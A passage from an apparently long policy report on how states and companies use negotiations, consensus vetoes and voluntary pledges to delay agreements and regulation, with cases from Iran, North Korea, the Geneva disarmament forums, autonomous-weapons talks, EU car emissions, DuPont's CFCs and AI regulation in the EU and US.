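The E3/EU, as the three governments and the European Union called themselves, presented their long-term proposal on 5 August (E3/EU 2005). Iran had already announced that it would restart Isfahan. The board of the IAEA (2005) recorded that Iran began feeding in yellowcake on 8 August and removed the agency's seals two days later. The Europeans then backed the American effort to refer Iran to the Security Council (Persbo 2005). Jenkins says the Europeans thought Iran had gone back on its side of the bargain but did not consider this dishonest, because Rouhani had never promised an indefinite suspension.

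The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, more than two years later than Rouhani had feared. The first UN sanctions followed that December. The 2013 interim deal included limits on Iran's nuclear work from the start.

### North Korea's frozen reactor and secret centrifuges

In the television interview, Mousavian's host asked whether Iran should have copied North Korea, which had expelled inspectors and withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mousavian replied that Iran had made far more progress by negotiating. But North Korea had negotiated too, and had been under a nuclear freeze for eight years.

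In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. They contained some 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and helped restart talks, which led to the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze the reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and two larger reactors under construction, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

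The freeze prevented a great deal of plutonium production. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, or 48 over eight years. With the plutonium in the stored rods, the total is about 75 kilograms, enough for 12 to 15 bombs at 5 to 6 kilograms each. American intelligence estimated that each year the two larger reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms, enough for another 45 to 55 bombs. That estimate is much less certain, because North Korea might have struggled to finish or run the larger reactors. It never completed either one after the freeze ended.

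Meanwhile, North Korea obtained centrifuges and designs from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. The Agreed Framework froze only the plutonium facilities, but it also committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The secret centrifuge work was therefore a clearer breach than Iran's construction at Isfahan, which fell outside the Tehran agreement's definition.

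American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted to the enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the small reactor and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. In 2007 American intelligence officials acknowledged that they were less sure how far the enrichment programme had advanced. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. This confirmed that it had been pursuing enrichment, but not how much it had built by 2002.

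The Americans had also fallen behind on their promises. Congress was slow to pay for the fuel oil, and shipments often arrived late. The agreement called for steps to reduce trade barriers within three months, but the United States did not ease most of its trade sanctions until 2000. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the power reactors until August 2002, too late to meet the 2003 target. Some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before anyone had to deliver the reactors. If they supported the agreement for that reason, they were also trying to buy time.

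North Korea caused some of the delay itself. It argued over South Korea's role in building the reactors, and the project stalled after a North Korean submarine ran aground on the South Korean coast in 1996. North Korea may have turned to enrichment because the Americans were slow, or it may have planned from the beginning to keep a second route to a bomb. The known purchases fit either explanation, since the large ones came years after the signing. In either case, the freeze at Yongbyon held, and between 1994 and 2002 North Korea gave up much more plutonium than its early centrifuge work could have replaced.

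### Six-Party Talks without a freeze

In August 2003 China brought together North Korea, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia for the Six-Party Talks. This time North Korea did not have to stop its reactor while it negotiated. China, its main trading partner, preferred talks to sanctions. North Korea used the time to make nuclear weapons, and publicly announced in February 2005 that it had them.

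In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. But North Korea wanted a power reactor before it disarmed, while the Americans wanted disarmament first. Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea. The bank froze about $25 million in North Korean funds, and after November North Korea refused to return to the talks until the money was released. The Americans thought it was using the dispute as an excuse.

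On 9 October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test. The explosion was small, at under a kiloton, and five days later the Security Council imposed sanctions. The talks resumed in December, well before the Americans arranged the return of the frozen funds, so the freeze had not made talks impossible. North Korea shut the Yongbyon reactor again in July 2007, but the talks broke down at the end of 2008 over how to verify its declaration. It tested a second bomb in May 2009.

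North Korea clearly benefited from three years of talks without a freeze on its nuclear program, but it is less clear that it was always stalling. For much of that time, the United States refused to negotiate one-to-one, and officials in Washington disagreed about whether they wanted a deal or a change of government in North Korea. North Korea would probably have built its bomb during this period even without the talks, but it might have faced heavier penalties.

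### The attack on Iran in June 2025

Relying on talks for protection can also leave a state off guard. In April and May 2025 the United States and Iran held five rounds of talks on Iran's nuclear programme, mediated by Oman, and planned a sixth for 15 June. The main dispute was again enrichment, which the United States wanted Iran to end. On 12 June the government newspaper Iran Daily (2025) quoted Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi on its front page as saying that a deal was "within reach" if the United States lifted sanctions and allowed enrichment. The same day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

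Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the scheduled round of talks. It bombed nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists, some of them at home. Iranian officials later told reporters that they had not expected an attack before then.

Israel was not a party to those talks, so its attack alone does not show that anyone had negotiated in bad faith. That depends on what the Americans intended. Hours before the attack, President Donald Trump said publicly that he did not want Israel to strike while a deal was possible. Israeli officials later told reporters that his opposition had been a pretence, meant to keep the Iranians on Israel's target list from moving to new locations. American officials did not confirm this, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel had acted alone. But Trump soon said that he had known about the attack in advance, and in November he told reporters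 he had been "very much in charge of that".

These statements make it likely that the Americans knew the attack was coming and let the scheduled next round reassure Iran. Iklé included deception among the side effects of talks, and this would be an example. The evidence that the talks had been a sham since April is much weaker. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and after the attack he pointed out that the deadline had passed. He may have wanted an agreement on his own terms and turned to force when he did not get one. The Israeli officials also had an interest in making American support look complete, and Trump often claims credit for military successes.

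The evidence of deception is stronger for the American strikes that followed. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack, citing a substantial chance of negotiations. American bombers struck three nuclear sites early on 22 June, Iranian time. The military had sent other bombers west over the Pacific as decoys. Trump may not have made his final decision by the 19th, but the announcement suggested that Iran had more time than it did.

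Iran said the attack killed about 1,100 of its people. The attack damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but after a ceasefire on 24 June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In September the Europeans restored UN sanctions through the snapback procedure.

### Fighting and talking in 2026

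The United States and Iran resumed talks on 6 February 2026, while the Americans assembled their largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 28 February, with the negotiations still open, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This attack is harder to call a surprise than the one eight months earlier, because the military build-up was public and Iran had already seen talks end in an attack. The timing of the attack does not show whether the build-up was meant to force concessions, to prepare for a war already decided on, or to keep both options open.

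Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in April, but talks in Islamabad failed within two days and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. The United States bombed Iran again in June and launched a second round of airstrikes after Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). The US military gave a different reason for attacking that month, the downing of an American helicopter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US strikes on Iran will not stop negotiations, officials, Donald Trump says*.

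The talks probably had not simply stalled. American officials said that negotiators had been narrowing their differences on four nuclear issues before the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*. Ynet's *talks between US and Iran continue despite overnight strikes* (2026) reports that Qatari mediators stayed in Tehran and talked into the early hours during the bombing. On 17 June the two governments reached an interim deal. They exchanged attacks again at the end of the month, days before technical talks meant to advance the deal, according to Batrawy's *Trump says the U.S. and Iran will meet in Qatar* (2026).

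By then neither side could treat talks as protection. That removes one reason to negotiate insincerely, since a state gains little by stalling if its enemy bombs it anyway. It also weakens the case for sincere talks. A government that expects an attack during talks has more reason to scatter its equipment and keep inspectors away from it, which makes any later agreement harder to verify.

Full-scale fighting resumed on 8 July. Two days later, an American official said technical talks on Iran's nuclear programme were continuing (Benari, 2026, *US maintains talks with Iran despite wave of retaliatory strikes*). The war had still not ended in early December.

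## Delay in forums where every state has a veto

Iran and North Korea had to offer something, or seem to, to keep other governments negotiating. In a forum that works by consensus, a state can cause delay without offering anything, because the others cannot act until it stops objecting. Two such forums meet in Geneva. The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members and exists to negotiate arms treaties. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and a few others, and its members can add protocols on new weapons.

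### How one state can hold up everyone else

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participant objects. The rule protects small states from hostile majorities and gives powerful states a reason to attend. But these forums apply it to procedure as well as to treaties, so a single state can block talks before substantive discussion begins.

A state's first chance to delay talks is when the agenda is adopted. In November 2026 two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosives left behind by wars, ended without adopting an agenda. Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that they stop if any member complained that they were being political. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, the target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.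 Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Many other bodies would have settled the dispute by a vote, but the CCW has no procedure for one.

Once members have an agenda, they need a mandate, which states the purpose of the talks. A mandate to "discuss" a weapon lets diplomats meet for years without drafting anything. A state that opposes a treaty can accept this mandate, take part politely, and object only when others ask to "negotiate".

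Members can delay a treaty by arguing about definitions, which holds up every clause that relies on them. These arguments are often sincere, since a definition determines which of a state's own weapons the treaty would cover.

A state can save its objections for the last night of negotiations, when the other delegations have no time left and may prefer a weak text to none. It can also wait for a mandate to expire. The Conference on Disarmament must agree on a programme of work every year, so any committee it creates lapses when the session ends, and a state that failed to prevent talks one year can try again the next.

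A government that objects in a consensus forum also avoids most of the blame it would get for walking out, because it keeps its seat and is only using a right every member has.

### The treaty to end production of bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are known as fissile materials. If states stopped making them for weapons, existing stocks would limit how many bombs anyone could build. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning their production for weapons. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate that the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon had worked out. Members disagreed about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks or only future production, so Shannon's report left them free to raise the question during the negotiations.

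Negotiations on the fissile material treaty did not start at first because India and other states wanted parallel talks on eliminating nuclear weapons by a fixed date, which the nuclear powers refused. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the conference set up a negotiating committee, but it met for only about three weeks before the session ended and its mandate lapsed. China then insisted on negotiating about weapons in space as well, and the United States refused. China dropped that condition in 2003. The following year the Bush administration said it doubted that anyone could verify the treaty effectively, although the 1995 mandate called for verification. Several governments had held up the treaty for more than a decade before Pakistan became the main obstacle.

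On 29 May 2009, after President Obama had restored American support for verification, the conference adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, and Pakistan joined the consensus. Over the summer, Pakistan objected to practical arrangements such as the schedule until the session ended. From early 2010 it said openly that it would not allow negotiations under the 1995 mandate.

Pakistan argued that a ban that covered only future production would lock in India's advantage in fissile material. It also pointed out that in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, had let India buy foreign uranium for its civilian reactors. India could then save its own uranium for weapons.

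Pakistan used the years that followed to produce a good deal of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group, estimated that Pakistan had about 2.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 100 kilograms of plutonium around 2010. By the early 2020s, outside estimates had risen to 4 to 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about half a tonne of plutonium. The margins of error are wide, but an extra 400 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for roughly 65 to 80 bombs at 5 to 6 kilograms each. Pakistan had one or two reactors making plutonium for weapons when the dispute began, and four by 2015. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 70 to 90 warheads in 2010 to about 170 in 2025.

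### Is it bad faith to block talks openly?

For most of this period, Pakistan was not acting in bad faith as this report uses the term. It did not pretend to want the treaty, and it gave a reason that other governments could check against India's stocks and the 2008 decision. Its conduct in the summer of 2009 is more doubtful. After accepting the programme of work in May, it raised procedural objections to the negotiation, and soon afterwards rejected the negotiation in principle. It may have changed its mind, or it may have accepted the programme because it did not want to be the only state to refuse.

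Critics ask why Pakistan did not let the talks begin. The mandate allowed it to raise existing stocks, and it could still have vetoed the final text. But a state that wants to avoid a treaty has good reason to block the talks from starting, because other states can take a finished text to a forum where it has no veto. In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the same conference, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

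One state's open refusal can also hide other states' reluctance. India officially supported negotiations while it kept making plutonium for weapons, and SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 60–80 warheads in 2010 to about 180 in 2025. India may have been sincere, but it did not have to show this while Pakistan objected.

Pakistan took over the conference's rotating presidency in August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The fissile material talks had still not begun. Pakistan's foreign office said the country would steer negotiations on the conference's annual report, as Pakistan Link's *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of UN Disarmament Conference* (2026) reported.

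### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find, select and attack a target without human intervention. In 2013 the CCW's members asked their chair to convene experts to discuss such weapons, and the experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The members then created a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017 and repeatedly needed a new mandate.

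In 2023 the members gave the group three years, its longest mandate, to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. They asked it to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group used nearly all the time available. In March 2026 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in a Reuters interview carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

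Russia argued throughout that international humanitarian law, the law of war, already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary standards and wanted each state to impose its own controls. India voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that nobody could switch off once launched and that could evolve by themselves, so the ban would have covered few weapons anyone was likely to build. China could therefore support a treaty without giving up much.

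The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, so a weather station sending data to a missile battery would not have counted. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the looser wording might include sensors and software that have only the potential to contribute to an attack. The chair had chosen this wording to avoid terms that delegations understood differently. That helped the group adopt a report but left the disagreement for later negotiators.

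American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report behind closed doors on the final day. They removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another that the weapons be predictable and reliable, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The revised report also no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, but it still said that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

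This looks more like hard bargaining than stalling, even though the objection came late and on a large scale. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten legal experts to rewrite a non-binding document, so they seem to have expected its wording to matter in later negotiations. A government that only wanted to use up time could have let the stronger text through and blocked the treaty talks in November.

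### The review conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which all members attend about every five years. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, called for negotiations in 2027. They proposed three sessions totalling 25 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing a timetable.

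Support grew during the conference, though counts used different criteria. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* included states that were merely open to negotiating. The International Committee of the Red Cross had earlier counted more than 70 states that supported starting negotiations.

The conference opened on 16 November with the dispute over observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia's demand was not necessarily a device to stop the weapons talks. Russia had just made the same demand at two meetings where nobody was proposing a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it had a real quarrel with the EU. The United States objected to the Russian conditions even though it also opposed binding rules.

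In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold favours a treaty and relies on unnamed delegates for some of the closed meetings.

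Overnight, the treaty's supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", but Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The final text gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus. Members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

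Thöni's argument has some merit, because the experts were at first allowed only to hold discussions and must now draft a text. But that change took thirteen years, and any member can still block the text from becoming law.

The charge of bad faith against Russia is weak so far, because Russia never hid its opposition to new law. The charge would be stronger if Russia spent the next two years drafting a text it had already decided to reject. The United States also opposed binding rules openly, but Russia's refusals that night spared the United States from casting the last veto. The treaty's supporters contributed to the delay too, because each time they accepted a weaker mandate, they postponed the choice between giving up and moving to another forum.

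### What armies fielded during the talks

Military use of AI advanced far over those years. Around 2024, a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones, according to the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

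Outsiders have difficulty confirming fully autonomous attacks, because wreckage may not show whether an operator approved the target. A news agency report that Digi.no published in August 2026 as *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* said that nobody had yet confirmed the use of weapons that select and attack people with no human involvement, but that armies had used partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran.

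The American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, according to the Washington Post. The safeguard on human review that American and Russian diplomats deleted in September would have applied to this work, even though a chatbot that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon. Meanwhile, on President Trump's orders, the Pentagon was rewriting its rules on autonomous weapons.

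These states gained time to develop weapons without new legal limits, but that does not prove they kept the talks going for that purpose. Russia and Ukraine would probably have built the same drones during their war even if the experts in Geneva had never met.

### Votes and breakaway treaties

A forum that requires consensus can still ban a weapon. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people before they were widely used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) offers this ban as a model for autonomous weapons. But no major army relied on those lasers, and the United States had renounced them weeks earlier. The CCW's members have not restricted another kind of weapon since 1996.

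When consensus fails, the majority can take a text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or negotiate a treaty among willing states. States that have done so have usually finished quickly.

| Treaty | How states avoided the veto | Time taken | Major states that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | Separate talks launched by Canada | 11 months from launch to text | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
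| Cluster munitions (2008) | Separate talks launched by Norway | 15 months from launch to text | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | General Assembly vote | 5 days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | Russia, India; the United States signed but did not ratify |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | UN conference that could vote | Under 4 months of negotiations | All nine nuclear-armed states |

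The breakaway talks moved quickly partly because the states with the most to lose were absent. A breakaway treaty removes a staller's veto but, in the terms of the earlier model, barely changes its fallback, since the staller can refuse to join and go on producing. A treaty can also be delayed after a veto is bypassed. The General Assembly adopted the 1996 test ban over India's objection, but the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

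Such treaties can still influence states outside them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades. In 2024 it began sending them to Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The restraint seems to have lasted as long as governments thought they could do without the weapon.

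States that favour a strong treaty can also use the veto. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India supported a CCW protocol that would have permitted some cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of them parties to the stricter 2008 treaty, opposed it, and it failed. They preferred no agreement in the CCW to one that would have made the weapons look acceptable.

A breakaway treaty would do little about fissile material. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they stopped making it for weapons, so the treaty would matter most for states such as Pakistan and India, which could stay out.

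There is a better case for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, because many countries could build them and have not yet decided whether to. In November 2026, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That process could produce a treaty well before the CCW's expert group finishes in 2028. But Russia and the United States would almost certainly refuse to sign, and they consider these weapons far more useful than they ever found landmines.

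## How firms use talks and voluntary pledges to postpone rules

A company cannot vote in international talks in Geneva or veto a law, but legislators usually consult the companies they plan to regulate. A company that expects a strict law can offer to talk, or promise to fix the problem itself. If legislators accept, they usually put the law aside until they see whether the promise works.

While talks or voluntary pledges postpone a rule, the company keeps selling. Customers come to rely on the product and suppliers build factories around it, so the same rule would cost more in five years than it would now. In the earlier model, the company's fallback is the law it would face without a deal, and delay improves that fallback by making a strict law harder to pass. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem this creates for governments, which can change a new technology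 cheaply but don't know what harm it will do until change has become expensive.

### Why a pledge can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives an economic explanation of such pledges. People who want a law will organise and lobby for it only if they expect it to improve matters by more than the campaign costs. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by voluntarily making enough of the improvement that the rest is not worth fighting for.

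Suppose a law would be worth 10 points to the public, but campaigning for it would use up 4 of them, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide an improvement worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won the law, and the companies avoid the stricter rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out the conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone in this way. If campaigning would instead use up 8 points, the companies need to offer only slightly more than 2, so a public that finds it hard to organise gets a weaker pledge.

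Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. The result fits the theory, though such places may differ in other ways, such as what local managers care about.

In this theory, companies make the improvement before the public decides whether to campaign. A company that makes a pledge instead asks the public to give up the campaign first and wait for the improvement. If people think a promise worth 7 points has a 50 percent chance of being kept, they should value it at 3.5 and campaign anyway. A company that does not intend to keep its promise therefore has a strong reason to seem sincere.

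Even a modest voluntary programme may be enough to postpone rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

### The carmakers' pledge of 1998

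In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted about 185 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The EU wanted to cut this to 120 and opened talks with the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA). In June 1998 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, promised to "consider the introduction of binding legislation" if the talks failed. That year the carmakers pledged to reach 140 grams by 2008. They were to do so "collectively", with no separate target for each company (European Commission, 1999). Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same pledge for 2009.

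Officials knew the pledge was in trouble years before the deadline. A Commission source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams per kilometre, according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*, and said this was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect to say". New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, even more than predicted, so the industry had made roughly 70 percent of the promised cut. A car that emits 14 grams per kilometre over the target adds 2.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 200,000 kilometres.

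By late 2006 the Commission was planning a law, which the carmakers opposed, as IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006) reports. The European Commission (2007) formally proposed binding limits in December 2007, with a target of 130 grams from 2012. ACEA wanted the start delayed until 2015, arguing that carmakers need years to develop new models, and the German government supported the industry. The final law, adopted in 2009, set the limit at 130 grams but did not apply it to all new cars until 2015. Companies that exceeded their limits faced fines of up to €95 per gram for each car sold.

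The official average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, had already credited the approaching law, along with high oil prices and new car taxes, for the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008. But the improvement under the law was smaller than it looked, because carmakers had become better at passing the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted 9 percent more on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42 percent more in 2015.

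The carmakers' 1998 pledge came eleven years before the law, but it probably did not cause the whole delay. The Commission had promised that year only to consider legislation, and Germany could have held up a proposal then as it did later. The industry missed its target of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre, but that does not show that the carmakers lied. Fiat and Peugeot-Citroën averaged just under 140 grams in 2008, while Daimler averaged about 175. Under a collective promise, each company can leave the effort to the others, so an industry can break the promise even if most of its members meant to keep it.

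### How DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

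The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont had been looking for substitutes for other uses, but cut back the research in the early 1980s. In *Du Pont*, the campaign group Greenpeace alleges that the company suspended the work once President Reagan took office because it knew there would be no political pressure to act. DuPont explained its position differently in 1986. It said it had concluded that there was time for more research because the theory predicted only gradual damage, scientists expected answers fairly soon, and world production had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

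The two accounts are compatible. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them without a rule requiring it, and a company that expected no rule had little reason to develop them. But CFC producers also cited the lack of substitutes as a reason not to regulate. By cutting its research, DuPont let producers keep making that argument for longer, whether or not it intended to.

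In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and a lawsuit by an environmental group was pressing the American government to decide on new rules. CFCs were also becoming less profitable, and DuPont had identified promising alternatives. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and more profitable market. A ban would force customers to switch to chemicals that only a few companies could make. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year and described DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes.

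DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Greenpeace quotes this as evidence of continued resistance, but it also fits the company's new interest in international rules, since a purely American rule would have let foreign competitors keep selling CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed that September, required cuts from producers in many countries and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

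In early 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined in regions well beyond Antarctica. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Writing for the company in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas said that its position had evolved with the best available science.

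The science explains the timing of DuPont's 1988 announcement well, but its 1986 change of position less well, because researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont eventually kept its 1975 promise, but it had left itself to judge when the evidence was good enough, so it could easily delay without openly breaking the pledge.

### The late code and the delayed EU rules

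The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, phases in its duties, including those for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. These developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for these models began.

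The Commission said participants had asked for more time to comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that model developers had received privileged access to the drafters. The developers may have weakened the text, but the duties still began on 2 August as planned, although the code was late. A company that wanted delay would therefore have gained little directly from the late code.

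The missing code strengthened the case for a wider pause. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. They said the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Swedish prime minister had also called for a pause. The next day a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

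On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay to the rules for high-risk systems (Euronews, 2025). These include software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications. The rules for them were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission's main reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards that would turn the law's general requirements into practical steps, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

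The European standards bodies were in fact far behind on the standards, which the Commission had asked them to finish by April 2025. A company could legally comply without the standards, but it would have had to work out its own method and might have had to change it later. Company employees and consultants hold many of the seats on the committee that writes the standards. This gives industry a way to cause delay, but standards are often drafted slowly, so the delay does not show that anyone caused it deliberately.

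Under the Commission's proposal, the start of the duties would have depended partly on when the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the standards committee can no longer influence when the duties begin. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those built into products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The same law also banned some additional uses of AI, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

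The delay may have lasting effects because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool during the extra 16 months can therefore keep selling it under the old conditions.

The companies that signed the July letter lobbied openly, stating what they wanted and why. They may have exaggerated their arguments, but they broke no promise, because they made none in return for the delay.

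### The White House accord of September 2026

In the United States, the companies did make promises. In September 2026 senators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the morning of 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

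President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent external auditors, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no dates and no means of enforcement.

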